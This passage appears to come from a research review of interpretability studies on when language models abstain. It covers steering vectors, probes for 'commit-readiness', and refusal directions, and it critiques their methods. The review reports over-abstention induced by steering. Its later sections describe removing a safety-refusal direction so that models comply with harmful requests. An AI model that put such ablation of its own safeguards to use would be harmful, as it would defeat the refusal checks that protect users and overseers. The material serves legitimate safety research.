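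Kumaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o treats errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions. The wording may also have contributed, because help from an all-knowing model is worth more than a blank answer, and an ideal chooser sets a higher threshold when abstaining is worth more. GPT-4o may also have estimated its own chance as lower than the confidence the researchers calculated from its probabilities. The models also differed in how they weighed confidence against the instruction. One extra point of confidence offset 1.80 points of stated threshold in GPT-4o, 1.49 in Qwen, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 0.66 in Gemma.

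The researchers selected the prompt that produced Gemma's result. With the wording they used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80% at that threshold, so the chosen prompt wasn't an isolated case. But Gemma's ability to apply a stated threshold clearly depends on the prompt's wording.

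### Why confidence and policy are hard to separate

The probability of abstaining is used to calculate both the steering vector and the main mediator, and it nearly determines whether Gemma abstains. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option 5 was more probable than the best answer. The mediator *M*₁ measures how much steering changed the gap between those two probabilities. Anything that makes Gemma switch between answering and abstaining must change that gap, whether it changes confidence, changes the threshold or directly makes "5" a more likely output.

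Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.37 and abstaining has 0.25, which were Gemma's averages without steering. Suppose also that a vector only makes the model more inclined to write "5", the abstain option, and raises its probability to 0.45. Because probabilities sum to 1, those of the four answers shrink in proportion. The best falls to 0.27, so the model now abstains. The mediator is (0.27 − 0.37) − (0.45 − 0.25) = −0.30, which the analysis counts as a large loss of confidence. Yet the best answer still has 49% of the four answers' combined probability, so the model's relative confidence in them hasn't changed.

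The policy mediator has a related flaw. It also uses the probability of the best answer, which falls in this example only because option 5 took some of its share. The second curve may therefore count some abstentions caused by a change of policy as the result of low confidence. These flaws in the mediators' definitions mean that the 67.1% can't show whether steering worked through policy, but they don't establish that it did.

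The experiment with stated thresholds illustrates the problem. When the researchers used GPT-4o's confidence from the earlier forced choices, its abstentions correlated about as strongly with confidence (−0.69) as with the stated threshold (0.63). When they used confidence measured in the same run as the abstentions, the correlation with confidence was −0.91 and the one with the threshold was only 0.11, even though the threshold was the only thing they had varied between prompts. They conclude that confidence measured in that run already reflects the decision, so they use the earlier measure. The mediation analysis can't avoid the problem this way because it relies on probabilities measured during steering, with the abstain option present.

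The vector probably does partly represent confidence. The high-confidence and low-confidence groups used to build it also differed in how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others. Of the probability not assigned to abstaining, the best answer had about 73% in the high-confidence group and 40% in the low-confidence group. The experiment gives good evidence that this direction affects abstention in Gemma, but weaker evidence about which stage of the decision it changes. A cleaner test would apply the same vector when the model cannot abstain and measure whether its confidence changes.

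### Neurons that respond to an assigned role

Experiments with a different vector come close to that test. In *Role-Sensitive Neurons*, Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied why a model answers more readily when a prompt calls it an expert. They added the option "I am not sure" to MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark that Zhang and colleagues also used. They then told three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer as an honest expert or an honest non-expert in the subject.

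| Model | Abstained as non-expert | Abstained as expert | Accuracy on answered questions, non-expert | Accuracy on answered questions, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.8% | 6.9% | 69.3% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.7% | 24.7% | 76.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.9% | 14.3% | 74.9% | 73.9% |

Huang and colleagues interpret this as a change in the models' willingness to answer, not in their knowledge. The results for Llama and Qwen fit that interpretation well. Mistral's accuracy dropped by almost 12 points, but its knowledge may still be unchanged, because a model with a lower threshold for answering will answer more questions that it is likely to get wrong.

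To find the activations responsible, the researchers selected questions on which changing the role changed the model's answer. At each layer, they computed a difference-in-means vector by averaging the difference between the expert and non-expert activations at the last token of the prompt. They then kept the 0.5% of entries with the largest differences and set the rest to zero. They call the entries they kept *role-sensitive neurons*. In Llama 3 8B, these are about 20 of the 4,096 entries in the residual stream at each layer.

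When Llama answered as a non-expert, adding four times this vector in layers 11 to 19 cut abstention from 44.77% to 3.73%. Subtracting three times the vector raised it to 65.13%. As a control, the researchers also tried randomly chosen neurons, which left abstention at 43.36%. The steering experiment on Gemma had no such control.

The added vector raised Llama's overall accuracy from 38.65% to 63.22%, almost exactly what it scored as an expert. For every 100 questions, it gave about 25 more right answers and 16 more wrong ones. Random guessing among four options would get only a quarter of the extra answers right, so Llama had been abstaining on many questions it could answer correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 69.3% to 65.5%, which would be expected if the vector made Llama more likely to answer any question, whether or not it could answer correctly.

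Changing the chosen neurons is enough to change abstention, but other neurons can change it too. Using the full difference vector reduced abstention even further, to 0.10%. In another experiment, the researchers set the chosen neurons in the middle layers to zero. Abstention in the non-expert role fell to 23.25%, while accuracy on the ordinary version of the test dropped by only 2.4 points. The non-expert prompt therefore seems to increase abstention partly through these neurons. Zeroing them had little effect on Llama in the expert role, so the model doesn't seem to need them to answer.

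This vector may also represent the model's upcoming choice, because the researchers built it from questions where the role changed the answer, often from "I am not sure" to one of the other options. But adding it also changed measures of confidence that don't depend on the probability of abstaining. When prompts offered no way to abstain, it raised the probability that the models assigned to their chosen answer. On a harder version of MMLU, it raised a model's average rating of its willingness to reason about each question from 4.9 to about 7.6 out of 9.

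The added confidence was often unjustified. With no assigned role and no option to abstain, Llama's accuracy on MMLU went from 67.4% to 66.4% when the researchers added the vector, and its score on one form of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 51.0% to 46.0%. In Mistral, the vector concentrated the probabilities much more on one answer without improving accuracy. An inspector who found this signal strongly active could expect the model to answer, but the signal isn't evidence that the answer is right.

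The direction seems to exist before a model learns to follow instructions, as Ferrando and colleagues found for their unknown-entity feature. When Huang and colleagues added the vector from the instruction-tuned version of Llama to the base version, abstention in the non-expert role fell from 61.17% to 7.39%. A vector built from the base model's own activations lowered it only to 42.59%, so later training may have made the direction clearer.

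They also tested whether steering affects longer answers by adding the vector at the end of a maths problem and letting the models write out their working. They counted assertive phrases such as "therefore" and divided the count by one plus the number of hedges and self-corrections. The ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.37 in Llama and from 0.31 to 0.33 in Qwen. Over 300 problems, Llama's assertive phrases rose from 334 to 427, but its hedges also rose, from 13 to 22. The vector made Llama's working sound more assertive overall, but counting phrases like "therefore" is a crude measure of confidence and doesn't show whether the model would go ahead with an action.

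## A signal after the answer that predicts whether the model will stand by it

In the steering study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's verbal confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, yet it helped predict when the model would abstain. In a follow-up study, Kumaran concluded that a model's confidence ratings mostly reflect *commit-readiness*, an internal state that predicts whether the model will stand by an answer it has given. The models in this study also answered benchmark questions rather than acting as agents.

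### Answering first and committing later

Like the rat experiment, the design separates a choice from the later decision to stand by it. In the first phase, the model answers a question. In a separate call, Kumaran shows the model its answer and asks how likely it is to be right. The model replies with either one of the ten labelled ratings from the steering study or a number from 0 to 100. The prompts in this phase don't mention abstaining. In the second phase, the model sees the question and its answer again. It chooses either A, which shows the answer to a fictitious user, or B, which tells the user "I don't know".

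Kumaran also calculated log-probability confidence from the first phase. The model doesn't yet have the option to abstain in that phase, so the option doesn't affect either kind of confidence. This avoids a problem in the steering study, where the probability of abstaining was part of the main measure of confidence.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered questions without written reasoning, using a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and a set of science and maths questions from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 in its reasoning mode) answered questions from these tests and two harder ones, SuperGPQA-hard and Humanity's Last Exam.

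In every combination of model and benchmark, the model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but sometimes only slightly. On SimpleQA, for example, Gemma 4 abstained after 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones. The standard prompt included a warning to be cautious, worded as in the steering study. Without this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72.2% to 34.6%.

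### The decision–truth gap

Kumaran scored each measure of confidence twice on the same answers, against correctness and against the later decision. The difference is the *decision–truth gap*:

gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

If the gap is positive, the measure is better at predicting what the model will do than whether the model is right. The table gives both scores for the models that answered without reasoning, with the labelled ratings as verbal confidence.

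| Benchmark and model | Verbal confidence: correctness | Verbal confidence: later decision | Log-probability: correctness | Log-probability: later decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
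| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The gap for verbal confidence averaged +0.16 across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt wording and rating format. For log-probability confidence, the average gap over 23 combinations was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reasoning models had about the same verbal-confidence gap as the other models, with a median of +0.16 over 16 combinations, only one of which had a negative gap. Many of the 46 combinations reuse the same model's answers to the same questions, so they provide less evidence than 46 independent combinations would.

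Verbal confidence has a large gap mostly because it predicts correctness poorly. In the table's averages, it scores 0.59 for predicting correctness, against 0.71 for log-probability confidence, while the two predict the later decision almost equally well (0.74 and 0.73). For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, log-probability confidence was the better predictor of both outcomes.

### Two explanations for the gap

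A model's ratings can predict its decisions better than they predict correctness, even when the ratings are purely estimates of correctness. Suppose a model rates half its answers 0.8 and the other half 0.6, and that 80% of the first half and 60% of the second are right. If it abstains whenever the rating is below 0.7, the ratings predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Their AUROC for correctness is only 0.62, a gap of 0.38, because many of the answers rated 0.6 are right and some of those rated 0.8 are wrong.

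Kumaran therefore compares two accounts. In the first, verbal confidence is a noisy reading of the model's evidence that its answer is right, and the model abstains when that reading is too low. In the second, verbal confidence combines this evidence with an inclination to commit that is unrelated to correctness.

To test them, Kumaran used log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the evidence. A linear regression predicted each verbal rating from it, and Kumaran kept the part that the regression couldn't explain:

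remainder = verbal confidence − (*α* + *β* × log-probability confidence)

Kumaran argues that if the first account is correct, the remainder is only noise and should predict neither the decision nor correctness. If the second is correct, the remainder should predict the decision but not correctness. The results matched the second account. For the labelled ratings, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for the decision and 0.49 for correctness. When Kumaran instead removed verbal confidence from log-probability confidence, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

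This result was much stronger for some models than for others. On SimpleQA, the remainder kept about 91% of the labelled ratings' power to predict decisions for Gemma 4, but only 17% for GPT-4o. Predictive power here is AUROC minus 0.5.

The test can rule out noise that affects only the model's rating. But if the model misjudges an answer, that error can affect both its rating and its decision. The remainder would then predict the decision without predicting correctness, as in the second account, even though it would be an error in the model's estimate of correctness. The test therefore can't distinguish a mistaken belief that an answer is right from a readiness to stand by the answer regardless. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence, and describes verbal confidence as a kind of confidence organised around behaviour.

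In several combinations, the remainder predicted correctness worse than chance. Kumaran treats this as strong evidence against the first account, since additional evidence about correctness shouldn't do worse than chance. But the subtraction alone can produce this result. Gemma 4 gave a numeric rating of 100 to 98.6% of its MMLU-Pro answers, and subtracting a multiple of log-probability confidence from a nearly constant rating reverses the log-probability ranking. The remainder's AUROC for correctness was 0.215, close to the 0.21 that would result from reversing log-probability confidence, which scored 0.79.

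Kumaran leaves this combination out of some analyses. However, the labelled ratings have only ten possible values, so the subtraction also reverses the ranking among answers with the same label. That should make the remainder worse at predicting the decision as well, so the finding that it still does is probably sound.

Log-probability confidence is also an imperfect proxy for evidence, especially in reasoning models. Once a reasoning model finishes reasoning, it usually gives one answer a probability close to 1, so this probability is a poor measure of any earlier uncertainty. For two of the benchmarks, Kumaran measured the probabilities after cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length. For SuperGPQA-hard, the AUROC for correctness was about 0.52 at that point and 0.58 after the reasoning was complete, so Kumaran used the later measurement.

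Verbal confidence predicted correctness better than log-probability confidence in four of the seven reasoning-model combinations where both were available. Because log-probability confidence is such a weak measure here, subtracting it removes little of the evidence a verbal rating may contain. The results for reasoning models therefore confirm that the gap exists but don't show which account explains it.

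### Where the model forms its confidence rating

If verbal confidence reflects a readiness to commit, the activations where the model forms its confidence rating should contain information about whether it will later stand by its answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found where Gemma 3 27B forms this rating. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request to rate the answer. A model's activations at one token can't depend on later tokens, so those at the line break can't reflect the request.

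Steering at the line break changed the ratings, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the next token had no effect. At the last token before the rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. The researchers also replaced the line-break activations for a highly rated answer with those from an answer the model had rated low. This lowered the rating, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same.

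They then used a shorter prompt to trace how the information travels. Stopping the last token from attending to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, while stopping it from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control condition. The model therefore seems to assess an answer as soon as it has read it and retrieve that assessment when asked for a rating.

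The assessment reflects more than the answer's probability. Six measures based on log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in verbal confidence, whereas activations at the line break explained 38%. The pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and largely in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. The interventions had only partial effects, so Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues describe this as the main route, but not the only one, in the settings they studied.

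### Predicting the decision from activations

In the later study, Kumaran recorded Gemma 4 31B's activations at the token just after its answer to each of 2,000 SimpleQA questions, before the model had seen the abstention prompt. He trained one linear probe to predict whether the answer was right and another to predict whether the model would later stand by it. The table gives their best AUROCs on held-out questions, along with those for all three confidence measures combined.

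| Prediction | Activations before the options and answer | Activations just after the answer | Confidence measures combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | 0.53 | 0.66 | about 0.66 |
| Whether the model will stand by it | 0.68 | 0.94 | about 0.82 |

Gemma 3 27B gave similar results after the answer, with 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness. In both models, the activations contained much more information about the coming decision than the ratings and probabilities did.

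The probe shows that the question, options and answer largely determine the choice Gemma 4 will make when given this particular abstention prompt. This doesn't mean that the model had already made a decision and stored it, since the two phases are separate calls and no internal state carries over between them. The abstention prompt repeats the question and the answer, so the model probably computes a similar internal state again before choosing A or B.

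Kumaran concludes from the rise (0.68 to 0.94) that the signal emerges largely after the model has answered. But the earlier measurement was taken before the model had read the answer options. Reading them could account for some of the rise, especially since the abstention prompt tells the model to abstain if no option is clearly correct. In the steering study, Gemma 3's activations after the options but before the answer already helped predict abstention. Measuring Gemma 4 at that point would show how much the answer adds.

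Kumaran also projected each of the 2,000 trials onto the decision probe's direction. The values formed two clusters, containing 84.3% and 15.7% of the trials. These shares closely match how often the model stood by its answer (84.7%) and abstained (15.3%). Kumaran interprets this as a nearly categorical signal to commit or abstain.

The clusters may look more distinct than they are. The paper places every trial along a single fitted direction and doesn't mention using held-out trials for this step. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a probe fitted to 2,000 trials could separate those same trials very well even if the labels were random, producing clusters that match the labels. The reported clusters are 3.06 standard deviations apart, which would give an AUROC of about 0.98 if both were normally distributed, higher than the 0.94 on held-out trials. The held-out result doesn't have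 this problem, so the decision is clearly predictable, but the evidence that the signal has two distinct states is weaker.

### Why a cosine near zero is weak evidence

The directions found by the decision and correctness probes had a cosine similarity of −0.01 in Gemma 4 at layer 38, where the decision was easiest to predict, and −0.025 in Gemma 3. Kumaran takes this as evidence that the models represent commitment and correctness separately.

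However, unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal. For two random vectors of *d* numbers, the cosine is zero on average and its typical size is

1/√*d*

This is about 0.016 for *d* = 4,096, so two directions of pure noise would probably also have a cosine close to zero.

The cosine of −0.01 between the decision and correctness probes is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two probes for the same property agree when fitted to different halves of the data. It would be informative if two decision probes had a cosine of 0.9 and so did two correctness probes, but it would mean little if probes for the same property reached only 0.1. The correctness probe is the greater concern, because its AUROC of 0.66 suggests that the data didn't determine its direction very precisely.

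Gemma 4's behaviour also makes a low cosine likely. It abstained almost equally often after right and wrong answers, so the correlation between being wrong and abstaining was only about 0.04. A direction that separates its abstentions from its commitments is therefore unlikely to align closely with one that separates wrong answers from right ones. The low cosine may just reflect this weak correlation, so it doesn't show that the model uses separate mechanisms. The same caution applies to orthogonal probes for whether an agent needs a tool and whether it will call one.

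The difference-in-means vectors for verbal confidence and log-probability confidence were much more alike. Their cosine similarity was 0.35 to 0.48 between layers 31 and 40 of Gemma 4, and it reached about 0.80 at layer 32 of Gemma 3. These values are far above chance, so the two measures share a substantial part of their internal representation.

### Steering with the part unique to verbal confidence

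Kumaran next tested whether the part that they don't share affects abstention. Each vector was the difference in mean activations, just after the answer, between the 100 answers with the highest confidence and the 100 with the lowest. To isolate what was specific to verbal confidence, Kumaran subtracted the component that lay along the log-probability vector:

**v**(unique) = **v**(verbal) − (**v**(verbal) · **u**) **u**

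Here **u** is the log-probability vector scaled to length 1. Kumaran added the result to Gemma 4's activations at the last token of the abstention prompt, one layer at a time, and tested this on 200 other questions.

Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often, but steering towards high confidence reduced abstention only slightly. Kumaran suggests that this is because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with, which left little room for a reduction. That is plausible, but the experiment provides good evidence of control in only one direction. Gemma 3 abstained on 68% of the questions and so had more room for a reduction, but its two vectors were too similar to separate cleanly.

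The part unique to log-probability confidence also changed abstention, so verbal confidence isn't the only signal that can influence whether the model abstains. This fits the earlier finding that both kinds of confidence predict that decision about equally well.

As in the steering study, Kumaran reports no comparison with random vectors of the same length. The steering was also stronger, at 12% of the size of the residual stream compared with at most 6% in that study, because 12% was the smallest strength that reliably changed behaviour. It is therefore harder to rule out that general disruption caused the effect, particularly since only one direction of steering had a strong effect.

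Kumaran added the vector at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to choose between A and B, so the vector could have acted on that choice directly. It probably doesn't encode the letter "B", since it comes from a phase when the model didn't have that choice. But the experiment doesn't show that the state just after the answer causes the later decision. The abstention prompt contains the answer, so Kumaran could have tested this more directly by steering at the token after the answer.

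Making the vector orthogonal to the log-probability vector removes only one direction, and other directions in the activations may still contain information about whether the answer is correct. The result is good evidence that log-probability confidence isn't the only internal signal that affects abstention, but it doesn't show whether the additional signal is a readiness to commit or another estimate of correctness.

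### Evidence from other research groups

No independent group seems to have repeated the two-phase experiment yet. The closest parallel is Miao and Ungar's *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026). They recorded a model's activations while it answered questions without any mention of confidence, and trained a probe to predict how often it would get each question right over repeated attempts. The probe's predictions were well calibrated, but its direction was nearly orthogonal to the direction for verbal confidence. Steering along the verbal-confidence direction changed the model's confidence ratings.

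These results support the view that a model can represent its accuracy without expressing it in its ratings, although the caution about cosines applies here too. They concern how ratings relate to accuracy, so they don't show that ratings reflect a readiness to commit.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that inflate its confidence ratings. They had two models of about 3 billion parameters rate their confidence in their own wrong answers, then replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the right one. They focused on cases where this made the model less confident. In these cases, a small set of attention heads and MLP layers, mostly in the middle and later parts of the network, pushed the rating up. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced the models' preference for high ratings by 74–79%.

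Verbal confidence can therefore contain a component that doesn't track correctness, as Kumaran's second account requires. But Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether this component also makes a model stand by its answers. If it affects only the confidence number the model writes, it would be closer to the noise in the first account.

They also steered ten of the components to improve calibration. This cut Llama 3.2 3B's expected calibration error on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.570 to 0.020, and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. These improvements don't necessarily mean the ratings became more informative. A model that was right 20% of the time and rated every answer 0.2 would do about as well on both measures.

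Some models give ratings that are too uniform to predict anything. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters gave a near-maximum rating over 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. The entropy of their output probabilities predicted correctness considerably better than the ratings did. Kumaran's finding may therefore apply only to models whose ratings vary enough.

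Wang, Zhou and colleagues seem to contradict Kumaran more directly in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026). They told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100, and let them answer or abstain. A right answer earned one point and abstaining earned nothing, so with a penalty of 10, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

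The models almost never abstained, even when their stated confidence was well below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 0.67 at penalties of 10 or more. Its choices matched what that confidence implied only 25.6% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. When the researchers made the decisions for GPT-5-mini by applying the threshold to its stated confidence, its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.537 to −0.087.

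The two studies can both be right because AUROC doesn't measure where a model sets its threshold for abstaining. In Kumaran's study, Qwen 3 abstained on 9% of SimpleQA questions, yet its numeric ratings predicted those abstentions with an AUROC of 0.88. So a model can be more likely than usual to withdraw an answer it rated low, but still stand by most of its low-rated answers.

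## Whether different reasons for abstaining share one direction

An agent may need to abstain because an instruction is ambiguous, because it lacks a fact, or because two sources disagree. If one direction in its activations governed all these cases, an inspector could monitor that direction alone. To test whether one does, researchers compute a direction for each reason, compare the directions, and check whether pushing the activations along one changes how the model handles the other cases. The models in these studies answered single questions or requests, and none acted as an agent.

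### One direction for safety refusals

This line of work began with safety refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Adding the resulting direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones.

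In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of directions that could both induce and suppress a behaviour, with little gain from adding more. They extracted sets of one, two, three and five directions from 200 contrasting pairs in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. One direction was enough for safety refusals, and different extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well.

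They also studied refusals produced by a prompt instruction to turn down every request. Even removing five directions didn't reliably stop these refusals. In Llama it had little effect, and in Qwen it damaged the text. But the model was following an instruction, so the result is weak evidence about uncertainty. The method may also have been at fault, because the researchers took the safety directions from the end of the prompt but took the others from the end of a complete response. A direction that distinguishes finished refusals from finished answers may not be the one that makes a model start refusing.

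### Pairs that differ in one phrase

Itai and colleagues extended the recipe from safety refusals to two kinds of uncertainty. They computed three directions in Qwen3-4B from pairs of prompts like these:

| Reason | The model should decline or ask | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
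| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (an invented title) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Harmful request | Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door | Write a tutorial on how to draft a weekly meal plan |

To make the pairs, the researchers had another language model, Kimi K3, find the decisive phrase in an existing question or instruction and replace it with one of the opposite kind. They computed each direction as a difference in means over 64 pairs and tested it on 128 other pairs.

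Earlier studies usually took the two groups of prompts from separate datasets, such as harmful instructions and everyday ones. Those groups also differ in topic, length and phrasing, and the difference between their means includes these differences too. Itai and colleagues scaled every direction to the same length, so any irrelevant part weakens the push in the relevant direction. If the irrelevant part is as long as the relevant part and at right angles to it, the push in the relevant direction is 71% of its full strength. If the irrelevant part is three times as long, it is only 32%.

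Directions from separately sourced prompts had consistently smaller effects than directions from matched pairs across all three reasons for abstaining. But the researchers tested both kinds of direction on matched pairs, which favored the directions that came from the same kind of prompt. Nobody has yet shown that matched directions also work better on ordinary questions.

A more basic limitation is that the missing-knowledge pairs contrast real entities with fictional ones. This treats every question about a real entity as answerable, although a model with 4 billion parameters will get many of those questions wrong. The resulting direction may mostly represent that a name is unfamiliar, like the unknown-entity features in Gemma 2, and may not respond when the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact being asked about.

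### Adding and subtracting the directions

Itai and colleagues steered one layer at a time, with pushes of 2 to 32 units. They mainly report results for pushes of 16, which changed behaviour most without garbling much text. At 32, in some settings more than 10% of responses degenerated, for example into repeated tokens.

Steering worked best in the middle layers. At some of these layers, adding a direction raised the abstention rate on ambiguous questions and on questions about fictional entities. It couldn't raise the rate for harmful requests, because the model already refused them all. Adding a direction also raised over-abstention for all three reasons, and subtracting one lowered the abstention rate for all three. Steering in the earliest layers often garbled the text, so the researchers excluded those results.

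Adding a direction increased both appropriate and inappropriate abstention, so it seems to have made the model more inclined to decline without improving its judgment of when to. Confidence vectors had a similar effect on Gemma 3. Random vectors of the same length caused no clear systematic change, though the researchers ran that control only once. The pattern across layers was nearly the same whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning first, with an average correlation of 0.94 for abstention and 0.93 for over-abstention.

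Some responses changed substantially. When asked about an invented baseball team's last no-hitter, Qwen first replied that it knew of no such team. After the researchers subtracted the missing-knowledge direction, it placed the team in a league and gave a date. When they added the ambiguity direction on a question about an unspecified bill, the model's response changed from a guess to a request to specify the bill.

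### Effects on the other reasons

The directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm each also affected abstention for at least one of the other reasons. Subtracting the ambiguity direction lowered abstention on fictional entities but had almost no effect on refusals of harmful requests. The missing-knowledge and harm directions each affected abstention for both of the other reasons. In one case, subtracting the harm direction led the model to invent an actress for a character who doesn't exist.

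Itai and colleagues compared the directions at the layers where each was most effective. The cosine similarity was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. All three values are small, though above the roughly 0.02 typical of random vectors with 2,560 dimensions. At a cosine of 0.19, one direction accounts for under 4% of the other's squared length.

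A small overlap may still be enough to explain the cross-effects. With a cosine of 0.19, pushing 16 units along the harm direction also moves the activations about 3 units along the missing-knowledge direction. Pushes of about that size along the matched directions also had effects. This calculation is only approximate because the cosines compare directions from slightly different layers.

In *Two Refusals or One?*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Aaliyan compared safety refusals with abstention on questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between the directions for the two behaviors averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. At the layer where the safety direction was strongest, the cosine was −0.039 in Qwen3-8B and 0.123 in Gemma 2 9B. These values agree fairly well with those of Itai and colleagues.

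However, the interventions seem to conflict. In Qwen3-4B, subtracting the harm direction reduced abstention for lack of knowledge. When Aaliyan removed the safety direction from Llama, safety refusals fell from 98% to 16%, but abstention for lack of knowledge showed no statistically significant change (82% before, 88% after).

The two studies used different models and prompts, and they also intervened differently. Aaliyan's ablation removes only the part of the activations that lies along the safety direction. Even at the highest cosine, 0.183, this would leave the knowledge direction with 98% of its length. The other study's subtraction of 16 units can push the activations well past zero, to values that may be unusual for any prompt. The ablation is therefore better evidence about ordinary behaviour, and it suggests that Llama can abstain without the safety direction when it lacks knowledge.

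Aaliyan couldn't test the reverse as well, because removing the knowledge direction had only a weak effect even on abstention for lack of knowledge. A probe on the same kind of activations distinguished the two groups with 100% accuracy on held-out prompts. The model may use other directions to decide whether to abstain, or the probe may have relied on a difference between the prompts that has little to do with that decision.

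### Studies that find much more overlap

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 between the directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusals. The study used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a copy of each trained further in both kinds of refusal. The original models had slightly higher cosines than the copies, so the extra training didn't cause the overlap.

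They report the cosine from the layer where it was highest, but Aaliyan's figure of 0.183 was chosen the same way, so this choice doesn't fully explain the gap. Differences between the models don't fully explain it either, because both studies include Gemma 2 9B, where the cosine was 0.71 in one and 0.12 in the other, though at layers chosen in different ways. Differences between the prompts are a more likely explanation.

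Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic. One prompt might ask for an invented person's phone number, and another for a real person's private number. Each has a closely matched control that the model should answer. This design removes many irrelevant differences, but it may also make the two reasons for abstaining more alike than usual, because a model might treat the request about an invented person partly as a privacy matter.

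The researchers also kept only sets where all six models declined the first two prompts and answered both controls, so both directions always include the change from answering to declining. Itai and colleagues selected prompts by what the model should do, and Qwen answered some that it should have declined. Their directions may therefore contain more about the question and less about the model's response. If so, the high cosines come partly from whatever the model does when it declines, which could be making a decision or preparing an apology.

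A classifier trained to recognise when the models would refuse for safety reasons was 80–86% accurate on the knowledge prompts. One trained on the knowledge prompts was only 58–63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. A single signal shared equally by both kinds of prompt wouldn't produce such a large difference.

Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to declining and only later represents why. Their evidence is a direction specific to missing knowledge, along which the two kinds of prompt separate only in the last few layers. But the model must detect some reason to decline before it can commit, so the late signal may only affect how it words its explanation. The separation could also look more sudden than it is, because activations often grow larger from layer to layer and the researchers didn't correct for this.

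Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for 11 categories, including harmful, incomplete and ambiguous requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. However, most of the directions come from subtracting the same average for harmless prompts, and that alone can produce an overlap. For example, if the averages for two categories and for the harmless prompts form an equilateral triangle, the two categories' directions are 60° apart and have a cosine of 0.5, even if the categories have nothing special in common.

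Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma made it decline 92–100% of the prompts it should decline and 93–100% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control knob, but differences between the directions are hard to detect when nearly every response is a refusal. The wording of the refusals did differ. For example, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while safety directions produced warnings about harm.

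When one safety direction was removed from Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, only 2–14% of their refusals on a mixed pool of previously declined prompts were reversed. Removing a direction computed from prompts of all 11 categories together reversed 70–87%. This is good evidence that the different reasons for refusing share a component that the models rely on, and that a safety direction alone captures it poorly.

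### Missing evidence in videos

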